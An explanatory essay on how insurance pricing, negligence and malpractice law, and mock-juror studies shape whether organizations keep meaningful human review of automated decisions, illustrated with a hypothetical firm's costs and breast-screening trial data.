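# Insurance and liability pressure to remove human oversight from automated decisions

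## How insurance and liability can favor removing the human check

Banks, hospitals, insurers and government agencies use software to make many routine decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, flag a scan, pay a claim or stop a benefit. Often they also use human review, in which a person examines an automated decision and can change or stop it. The usual argument for human review is that software makes mistakes and people catch some of them.

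The case for a human check gets weaker as the software improves. Once a system makes fewer errors than the people who used to do the job, a reviewer adds expense and delay and sometimes overrules a correct decision. Insurance costs and legal liability can then encourage an organization to drop the reviewer. They can also encourage it to strengthen the check, or to adopt nominal review, where a person signs off on decisions without the time, information or skill to change them. The effect varies a good deal between, say, a hospital and a trading desk, but the mechanisms are much the same. They involve both insurance and tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

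### What the reviewer is there to do

People oversee software in different ways. A loan officer may approve every decision before it takes effect. A controller may watch a system run and step in when something looks wrong, without approving each decision. An auditor may check a sample of last month's decisions, which can lead to a repair but comes too late for anyone those decisions hurt.

Lawyers and engineers often call a person who takes part in a decision "in the loop" and one who supervises the process "on the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey of how law affects these arrangements, counts both as "in the loop" if the person can intervene in an individual decision. Its definition deliberately does not require the person to be effective, because the laws it surveys so often require someone's involvement without any check on whether that person can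 do the job.

They also list nine roles the person might fill. The obvious one is correction: fixing errors, adjusting for unusual circumstances, and countering bias. A person may also serve as a backstop when the system breaks down (resilience), slow the process (friction), give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or answer for it afterward. Finally, a person may stand in for human values or show that someone did something, preserve a human job, or link the system to its users. Only correction and resilience have much to do with how many claims an insurer pays, so a calculation based on claims will assign most of the roles zero value.

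Human review can prevent many wrong decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and garnished their wages with no human involvement, and an audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is much better but still terrible. Reviewers can also do damage, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a cross-disciplinary attempt to define effective oversight, counts the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those it removes.

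### What goes into a premium

A premium is the price of insurance. Setting one is awkward because the seller doesn't yet know what the product costs. A soup company knows the cost of a can before it sells it; an insurer may find out years later, when the last claim closes. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a training text for actuaries (the specialists who work out insurance prices), give the basic equation:

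Premium = losses + cost of handling claims + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

Underwriting expenses are the costs of selling and servicing policies. Actuaries estimate the losses by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and adding the results to get the expected loss. The first principle in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) is that a rate estimates the expected value of future costs. Actuaries then add a charge for random variation and an allowance for catastrophes.

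A human reviewer affects this equation only by changing the losses or what the insurer believes about them. Under the same principles, an insurer adjusts a business's premium for that business's claims record when the record is "sufficiently credible", which in practice means large enough to be predictive. Otherwise the insurer pools the business with similar ones and bases the premium on the group.

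Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and on what terms, can also apply a credit or surcharge based on their judgment of the business, a practice called schedule rating. In Washington State, the Washington Administrative Code's *Schedule rating plan rules* cap the adjustment at 25% in either direction for general liability and several other kinds of commercial insurance. In Pennsylvania, PCRB's *PA Schedule Rating 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2025) put the average credit at 24%, though experience supported only about 1%. Surcharges were much closer to what experience supported. Underwriters who misjudge credits this badly could presumably overvalue or undervalue a human reviewer too.

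### An invented firm

Suppose a firm makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its staff alone would get 1,000 wrong, and its AI alone gets 400 wrong. The firm adds a reviewer who can override the AI by replacing its decision with another. The reviewer corrects 120 of the 400 errors but also overrides 150 correct decisions, which leaves 430 errors. One error in ten brings a claim, each claim costs $20,000, and the review costs $500,000 a year, or $5 a decision.

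| | Errors | Claims | Cost of claims | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 100 | $2,000,000 | none |
| AI alone | 400 | 40 | $800,000 | none |
| AI with reviewer | 430 | 43 | $860,000 | $500,000 |

This reviewer is fairly careful, leaving alone 99.85% of the 99,600 decisions the AI gets right. But correct decisions outnumber wrong ones so heavily that the few needless overrides add more errors than the reviewer removes by catching 30% of the AI's mistakes. The problem gets worse as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more correct decisions to override.

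A reviewer who caught more of the AI's errors wouldn't save money either. Each error costs $2,000 in expected claims, so a $500,000 review has to prevent 250 more errors than it introduces to break even. With 150 wrong overrides, the reviewer would need to catch all 400 of the AI's errors to reach that point.

The size of the claims could change the answer. If the errors caught would have led to claims averaging about $67,000, while wrong overrides still led to $20,000 claims, the review would pay for itself. The result then depends on whether reviewers catch the expensive mistakes, and rare catastrophic ones need a separate calculation. Breast screening offers some evidence on how often real reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly override correct decisions.

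Auditing is far cheaper. Checking 2,000 decisions afterward at the same $5 each would cost $10,000 and create no wrong overrides. But the sample would contain only about eight errors, and the harm from them would already have happened.

Dropping the reviewer lowers the premium much less than the wage bill. In one example, Werner and Modlin set aside 15% of premium for variable expenses and 5% for profit, leaving 80 cents of each dollar for claims and other costs. At that rate, the extra $60,000 in claims adds $75,000 to the premium. Dropping the reviewer therefore saves the firm $75,000 on insurance and $500,000 in wages. The firm gains from removing the check even without a discount, as long as the insurer doesn't charge more for the removal.

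Even an insurer that wanted the reviewer to stay would struggle to pay for the review. With $860,000 in expected claims, the premium is about $1.1 million, ignoring the insurer's other costs. The largest credit Washington allows on that premium would be roughly $270,000, a little over half the cost of the review.

### Negligence and the missing bargee

Liability insurance pays what a firm owes to others, so the size of the claims depends on how much courts make the firm pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes negligence law as a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries. Professionals are negligent if they fall below the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable member of their profession.

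The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a dispute over a missing attendant. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men working with a tug adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly. The barge drifted off with five others, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before it broke away.

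In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand put the answer in algebra. If P is the probability of an accident, L the loss it would cause and B the burden of adequate precautions, the owner is liable for omitting them when

B < P × L

Hand held that it was fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight, because the wartime harbor was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges about. He left open whether one was also needed at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

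Another part of the ruling applies just as directly to automated decisions. Hand did not reduce the owner's recovery for the collision, because there was no reason to think the men handling the lines would have listened to the bargee's protests. The bargee's absence reduced the recovery only for harm that a bargee could have prevented. By that reasoning, human review has no value as a precaution if the reviewer cannot change the decision, even if the reviewer is diligent.

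For the invented firm, the cost of review (B) is $500,000. The negligence test compares B with the expected harm that review prevents, which is minus $60,000 because review adds claims. On these numbers, the firm isn't negligent for leaving the reviewer out.

However, Hand's formula can require a review that costs more than it saves an insurer in claims. In the example, nine in ten errors bring no claim, though someone may still have suffered. Suppose a better reviewer removes a net 100 errors. That saves $200,000 in claims, less than the $500,000 cost, so the firm would save money by skipping the review. But if each unclaimed error does as much harm as a claimed one, the reviewer prevents $2 million of harm, and the firm would owe the review under Hand's formula.

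### Where the pressure comes from

Lower premiums are the most direct way insurance can encourage a firm to remove human review. Weil and colleagues point to the discounts car insurers offer for safe driving, and expect premiums tied to safety standards to influence AI developers similarly. If unreviewed decisions produce fewer claims, the same pricing would reward a firm for ending review. A large company with a high deductible pays most of its own claims, so it saves money as soon as claims fall, without waiting for an insurer to lower its premium.

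The standard of care can also shift. Crootof and colleagues summarize an argument by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that once medical software performs well enough, following its recommendations becomes the standard, and a physician who departs from them is liable for any resulting injury. Physicians would still be present, but they would have less and less to decide and their skills would fade. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues thought this outcome was some way off.

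Wrong overrides create a liability of their own even before the standard shifts. A plaintiff can easily show from the log that the machine had the right answer and an employee changed it, and employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. When the AI itself fails, Weil and colleagues expect liability to fall mostly on the system's developers and providers, although a user who knew or should have known its limits may also have to pay. The 15 claims from wrong overrides plainly fall on the invented firm. It might pass some of the AI's 40 claims to its supplier, but a reviewer who has approved the faulty decisions could make that harder.

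The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may widen the gap, because it should make suppliers easier to sue. The directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

Lawmakers can also reduce liability for those who automate. Weil and colleagues propose easing liability for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future self-driving cars, while tightening it for AI agents. Some existing rules reward automation unintentionally. Crootof and colleagues explain that YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human decision would raise expectations of a costly analysis of fair use, the American exception that permits some copying. Even where the law doesn't address automation, speed and cost favor it.

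### What keeps a person in place

Insurers can discourage firms from removing human review by using exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy. If a policy excludes losses from AI decisions that nobody reviewed, the firm must pay for those losses itself, so it has to pay for reviewers if it wants its AI decisions covered.

Legislators can require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* stresses that the person must be able to override the system, not merely be present. Colorado's law on government use of facial recognition similarly requires "meaningful human review" by trained people with authority to alter the decision.

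Other rules can be met without an actual human review. In the United States, software that supports a clinician's decision can avoid regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Crootof and colleagues point out that the statute requires only that the designer intend this. In practice, the clinician may not have time for the review.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the people behind it. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after a confusing navigation system let the destroyer's helmsmen transfer steering control without realizing it. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. Crootof and colleagues, drawing on a ProPublica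 investigation, report no known consequences for anyone who developed or deployed the system.

A company that expects courts to behave this way has a reason to keep a person near the decision but very little reason to give that person power over it. I suspect that much nominal review comes from these incentives.

### When the pressure exists

Insurance and liability favor removing the human check only if the check does not reduce insured losses, the insurer can tell that it doesn't, and the law lets the firm remove it.

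Human review reduces losses on some tasks but not others. Michigan's reviewers clearly reduced errors, so an insurer covering that agency would have had good reason to want more of them, whereas the hypothetical firm's reviewer increased errors.

The difference is harder to detect than the table suggests. The invented firm has 40 claims a year without the reviewer and 43 with one. If claims arrive independently, chance typically moves such totals by about six either way. An insurer would need nearly 40 years of claims from two otherwise identical firms, or one year of claims from a few dozen such pairs, to detect the gap with ordinary statistical confidence. Real firms are never that alike, and their systems change every few months. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that accurate pricing is nearly impossible at present because AI systems are opaque and unpredictable, though it predicts that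 the market will mature as cyber insurance did, with premiums tied to specific safety practices. Until then, an insurer that can't tell whether a reviewer helps may charge the same either way, which leaves the firm its $500,000 saving, or it may require a human reviewer as a precaution.

It is also often unclear what the law permits. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and there is no proposed replacement. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, contracts will settle whether a firm's human fallback is real, if anything does. The wording of insurance policies therefore matters more than usual.

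## Medical diagnosis: what malpractice law rewards

Medical malpractice law is negligence law applied to doctors and hospitals. A patient who sues must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this, more likely than not, caused the injury. Diagnostic errors are a major source of claims, especially in radiology, where AI is most advanced. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that, over 30 years of US claims, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. An AI that made fewer of these errors would be worth a lot to an insurer.

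### How malpractice law could push doctors out

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law could drive doctors out of diagnosis and leave medicine worse off. They assume that an AI will someday beat doctors at some diagnostic task by a statistically significant margin. In the simplest case, it misses fewer illnesses without raising more false alarms, or raises fewer false alarms without missing more illnesses.

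Froomkin and colleagues argue that courts will expect doctors to use AI once the evidence clearly shows it is more accurate. A hospital that relied on its doctors alone would have to explain to a jury why it chose the less accurate method. It also couldn't easily argue that the AI was too expensive. An MRI scanner costs millions of dollars and has to be on the premises, but a small rural practice can send its images to an AI running elsewhere. They expected hospitals and insurers to make such tools compulsory fairly quickly.

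Doctors would then become reluctant to override the AI. The paper calls overriding a more accurate system "a terrible malpractice risk", because any wrong override is easy to sue over. Unless the AI's diagnosis was plainly ludicrous, a doctor who makes an error by following it is much safer, because they complied with the standard of care.

For a while the law might still require a doctor, because doctor and AI together may do better than either alone (the evidence from breast screening comes later). Once the AI alone does as well as the pair, using it alone meets the standard of care, and hospitals have a financial reason to remove the doctor. At first a hospital pays for both the AI and the doctors, so its bills go up. It can save money by having fewer doctors check more cases each, until they have time for little more than a cursory check. This is nominal review, and the doctors remain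 liable for any errors they miss. Froomkin and colleagues thought that eventually the doctors would rebel, their insurance would use up much of the savings, or hospitals and insurers would force them out.

Diagnostic AI learns mostly from images that expert doctors have labeled, so losing those doctors could make it harder to train new systems. If someone invented a sharper scanner, a radiologist could probably read its images straight away, but an AI trained on the old images would need new labeled examples, and there might be few radiologists left to label them. The old AI could do some of the labeling if patients had both kinds of scan, but with CT, that would expose a lot of people to extra radiation.

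The problem gets worse if AI also chooses the treatment, because the records then show only what happened when doctors followed its recommendations. If the AI consistently misreads some set of symptoms, nobody tries the alternative treatment that would reveal the mistake. Froomkin and colleagues call this a "monoculture", a form of correlated failure in which many decisions go wrong together because they share a model.

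Their remedy is for courts or legislatures to fix the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, even once the AI performs as well without it. A patient then couldn't argue that overriding the AI was automatically negligent, though the doctor would still have to justify the decision. They also considered making an override malpractice only if it was grossly negligent, but worried that doctors would override too freely. They admit that their proposal has "more than enough of a whiff of the Luddite", that it would be expensive, and that "meaningful" is vague.

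The rule would also be hard to enforce through lawsuits. A patient harmed by an unreviewed AI diagnosis would have to show that a review would probably have caught the error. If reviewers catch 30% of the AI's errors, like the reviewer at the invented firm, most patients can't show that without evidence particular to their own case, which is the same problem as with the missing bargee. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, which would help, but elsewhere a hospital could skip the review and lose few cases. Future patients, who have the most to gain from preserving doctors' skills, also aren't parties to these lawsuits.

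### When a whole profession can be negligent

The traditional rule in malpractice law makes the first step, in which courts require the AI, less likely. Businesses in most trades can't escape a negligence claim by showing that their competitors do the same thing, but doctors largely could. A patient had to show that the doctor had departed from accepted practice, and if few doctors use AI, working without it is accepted practice.

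The classic case against deferring to custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Learned Hand's opinions. In 1928 the tug went to sea without a working radio, missed the storm warnings and lost a barge it was towing. Hand held the owner negligent even though coastal tugs had no general custom of carrying radios, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The decision departs from custom a little less than its reputation suggests, since Hand noted that some tugs did carry radios and there was no settled custom either way.

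*Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further, in a medical case. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The Supreme Court of Washington held that one such patient's doctors should have done the test anyway, because it was cheap and undetected glaucoma does serious damage. Critics attacked the decision, and as Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge, no other court followed it directly. The case shows that a court can require more than customary medical practice, though courts rarely want to.

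Still, medical custom has been losing influence as the legal standard. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 2000 count in which a dozen states had expressly rejected deference to medical custom and another nine had restated their test in terms of a reasonable physician. By 2009 almost half the states used a reasonable-care standard. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, also moved away from custom and toward "reasonable medical care". *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes this change. Juries may override customary practice under the new standard, according to Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary for clinicians, but each state decides how much of the standard to adopt.

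Medical custom can also change quickly by itself. Automated defibrillators became standard equipment for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. But liability can keep a technology in use even when doctors have good reason to doubt it, as with electronic fetal monitoring. Early studies suggested that monitoring babies' heartbeats during labor would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but patients kept winning malpractice verdicts, and hospitals still use the monitors in most US births.

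This makes the first step fairly plausible, but the history offers much less support for removing the doctor. The radio and the glaucoma test were additions, and Hand did not suggest that a radio could replace a tug's captain. A hospital that buys the AI and keeps its radiologists would not be liable under these cases. Malpractice law pushes the hospital to buy the AI and its doctors to agree with it, but the pressure to dismiss the radiologists comes mainly from their salaries, which Froomkin and colleagues put at a median of about $400,000 in 2015. They accept that economics alone could lead to much the same result.

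### Is beating the average doctor enough?

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites Froomkin and colleagues' claim and argues that an AI's statistical superiority alone creates no duty to use or follow it. The article concerns English law, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did (the *Bolam* test, 1957) and that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997).

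According to Berz, doctors have a duty to use an AI only when regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctors have enough information about its data and limits to judge when to trust it. NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments work and are worth the money. Doctors have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the AI made it. Even then, they may depart from it for a reason grounded in evidence, such as a patient who differs from those in the training data, but not because of unease alone.

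Berz's main reason is that negligence cases are about individuals. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in a given case, and it may do worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data.

The point about patients is strong, because any court could understand why a doctor would override an AI with a known weakness on one kind of patient. The point about doctors is weaker. Negligence law holds people to an objective standard partly so that courts don't have to assess each defendant's abilities, as Berz explains elsewhere in the article. A radiologist who claims to be better than the AI would need figures to prove it, and average radiologists, by definition, don't have them.

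The two positions are also closer than they first appear. Once NICE has endorsed a sufficiently transparent tool, Berz would expect doctors to use it by default and to explain why if they don't. In the United States, Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* similarly predicts lawsuits over failure to use AI once professional groups write it into their guidelines. But it matters a good deal for human review whether the duty comes from an institution or from accuracy figures alone, because a body that endorses an AI can also specify how a doctor must check it and how long the check should take.

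Berz would also let courts draw conclusions against a hospital or doctor who failed to record what the AI recommended and how the doctor responded. Doctors have mixed feelings about such records. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. All ten worried that colleagues would rely on AI without thinking, which could itself be negligent. Three worried that AI might disrupt the ways they now limit their legal risk, and one of them feared that a record of accepting or rejecting its advice could affect liability. A log that shows an override without the reasons for it is probably the most damaging kind of record to have in court.

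### What mock jurors punish

Most malpractice suits settle, but the settlements depend on how the parties expect a jury to decide. Researchers have therefore studied how members of the public judge hypothetical cases.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analyzed answers from the 1,356 who passed comprehension and other checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with help from an AI, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

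Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany, where courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case. Their German sample included 248 physicians.

| AI recommends | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
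|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Rejecting standard advice from the AI was the worst choice in all three groups. When the AI gave unusual advice, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor, which is surprising in a field that has relied so heavily on custom. The German physicians seemed to give the AI's advice more weight than the laypeople did.

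Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. But in online surveys of US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the public is coming to regard disagreement with an AI as negligent in itself.

Because every patient in the study's design came to harm, doctors who rejected the AI's advice had always rejected good advice, and doctors who accepted it had always followed bad advice. Participants were generally more lenient toward the doctors who followed bad advice than toward those who rejected good advice. The same selection occurs in real lawsuits, since patients don't sue over an override that saved them. A doctor can therefore be sued for a bad override without getting any credit in court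 for good ones.

The effect is larger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases of a radiologist sued for missing something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

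Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong, only a third sided with the patient. A hospital that measures its AI's error rates therefore gives its doctors a better defense and a better idea of when to override the AI.

These results concern radiologists who dismiss something the AI found. Ordering more tests after the AI gives the all-clear is much safer legally, because missed illnesses lead to more radiology lawsuits than false alarms do. A cautious radiologist will therefore follow up anything that either of them finds suspicious. This leaves radiologists in their jobs but without much of their freedom to overrule the AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, has pointed out that the extra follow-up also subjects patients to anxiety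 and unnecessary tests, and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

A follow-up by the same group suggests that liability can also favor more thorough human review. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports how 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed the same brain bleed after the AI had flagged it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when there was one reading, compared with 53% when there were two.

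If losing a case costs the radiology average of $344,197, that 22-percentage-point difference in the chance of losing saves about $76,000 on average per lawsuit of this kind. The radiologist needs to look again only at scans that the AI has flagged. At an assumed $10 per second look, the extra work would pay for itself if more than one in 7,600 flagged scans led to such a lawsuit.

However, jurors in the experiment rewarded the procedure of reading twice even though it did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A hospital might get the same credit for a second reading that lasted three seconds, unless the patient's lawyer obtained the timestamps. It is also unknown whether two readings help when the AI misses the abnormality, as AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, noted in its account of the study.

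Jurors sometimes want to blame the AI itself, which the law doesn't allow. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment on AI accidents in general, a third of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI system. When they learned that it could not bear fault because it was not a legal person, they often moved that share to the user or the victim. If jurors in malpractice cases do the same, a doctor who signs off on an AI's diagnosis will bear some of the fault that jurors would otherwise assign to the AI.

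### Rules that reward keeping a doctor

The company that made the AI benefits from having a doctor who can be blamed. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor, who is supposed to know the patient and weigh the risks. If the rule extends to diagnostic software, a developer can list the AI's weaknesses in the instructions and leave the doctor to deal with them. Without a doctor, the developer would have to find a way to warn patients directly, and would lose the co-defendant it could most easily blame.

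Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Brooklyn Law School, criticizes broad readings of the doctrine in *When medical robots fail*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. He wants courts to distinguish between complementary automation, which helps a professional, and substitutive automation, which replaces one. For example, some prescribing software warns the doctor that two drugs may interact badly and lets the doctor decide. If the warning is wrong, Pasquale would let the patient sue both the doctor and the vendor for negligence. Other software prevents the doctor from prescribing the drugs together. If the patient needed both, Pasquale thinks the vendor and developer should face strict liability, meaning they pay even if they took reasonable care. The hospital might be liable too, and legislatures could cap the compensation.

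Strict liability would make removing the doctor more expensive. Patients would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless, so the developer would pay for more of the AI's errors and have to include that cost in its price. Pasquale intends strict liability to deter hospitals and developers from automating too early, and to preserve a workforce that can notice when the machines go wrong.

But the proposal depends heavily on what courts count as substitution. In Pasquale's example, the doctor is no longer responsible because the doctor cannot override the system. A developer could avoid strict liability by adding an override button and a doctor with no time to use it. Unless courts asked whether the doctor had a realistic chance to disagree, strict liability for substitution would encourage nominal review.

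US device regulation creates a similar incentive by exempting software whose recommendations a clinician can independently review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate, clinicians can still review the basis for the recommendation, and the other conditions are met.

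The exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images, which rules out most radiology software. An AI that reads scans is a device whether or not a doctor checks its work. The FDA does not always require a doctor's involvement, and in 2018 it authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor's input. The exemption matters more for software that works from patient records and published guidelines, because developers can avoid a regulatory review by keeping a clinician in the process.

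### Insurers and courts so far

Malpractice insurers expect patients to keep suing doctors rather than AI developers. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics in *An unstable situation* (2026) that when AI harms a patient, "somewhere in that loop is a human physician, and that physician will be sued". Anderson expects AI to follow the pattern of electronic health records, which have caused many problems but very few lawsuits against their makers. Suing an AI developer is possible but would take years, and a ruling in one jurisdiction wouldn't bind courts elsewhere.

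Insurers have published little about what they charge doctors who use AI, or whether they charge less for AI without a doctor. The insurance coverage of a system that renews prescriptions in Utah, discussed two sections below, is unusual. Insurers have little experience on which to base a price. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends about 95% of Canada's practicing physicians, received only 46 requests for advice about AI in the two years to February 2025, according to *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, and these were questions and concerns rather than claims. An insurer that expects juries to punish doctors for disagreeing with an AI might still encourage them to defer to it, long before the insurer has enough claims to justify a discount.

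No court appears to have held a doctor or hospital negligent for failing to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review published in October, concludes that because using medical AI is not yet customary, failing to use it is not yet negligent. But a doctor can already get into trouble for following a wrong recommendation or rejecting a correct one. The review also cites a September report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

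## Breast screening and other image reading: what a doctor's check adds

Froomkin and colleagues thought the law might keep doctors in diagnosis for as long as a doctor and an AI together did better than the AI alone. That might still be the case after the AI beats the average doctor. Breast screening is a good place to test this, because screening programs record each reader's decision and later learn which women had cancer.

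### Two readers for every mammogram

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, a breast X-ray. Most other countries use double reading, in which two people each read the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a panel decides in a step called arbitration. Some centers send every proposed recall to the panel.

Double reading is already a form of human review, in which one person checks another, and it takes a lot of staff. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%. The pressure to automate here comes much more from that shortage than from insurance.

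The largest completed randomized trial is Sweden's MASAI, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest risk scores and one read the rest. A single radiologist read about 90% of scans in the AI group, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

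The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*. An interval cancer is one found after a clear scan and before the next screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

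| | AI with one or two readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. The effect on interval cancers is less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper figure is just within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided to tolerate. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would presumably have been detected later or never. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

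Every woman in MASAI still had a radiologist look at her scan. The trial is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readings, but it doesn't show what happens without the first. England's new trial won't show that either. It began in November 2026 at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it will enroll 700,000 women and test AI in place of the second reader.

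### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

When an AI is one of the two readers, arbitration becomes a human check on the AI. To measure the effect of that check, Warren and colleagues took past scans of 50,000 women from two London centers, with more than three years of follow-up, and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI's. Then 22 human readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each center's rules would have sent to a panel.

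The AI had flagged 3,124 healthy women for recall, and the pairs correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer, so they prevented about 25 needless recalls for each cancer they dismissed. These centers recall about four healthy women for every woman with cancer, so this was a reasonable tradeoff by their own standards.

The AI was also right only by luck in some of the 93 cases. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who looked at the marked spot and saw nothing had good reason to dismiss the mark.

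Needless recalls rarely lead to lawsuits, but mock jurors are harshest in cases like that of a woman whose cancer a panel dismissed after the AI flagged it. An insurer's claims record would therefore include some of the 93 and almost none of the 2,307, so a check that helped patients could look unprofitable.

The check also removed most of the AI's potential to detect cancers earlier. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together had flagged about a third of the cancers that later appeared between screenings or at the next round. After arbitration, under 9% of them remained flagged. Overall, the AI with its human check found about as many cancers as two humans had.

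Much of the reviewers' advantage came from information the AI did not have. They could see a woman's earlier scans, and readers said these scans had affected the decision in 60% of the arbitrated cases where they were available. A lump that hasn't changed in three years is much less worrying than a new one. A developer could give the AI those scans too, so this part of the advantage may not last.

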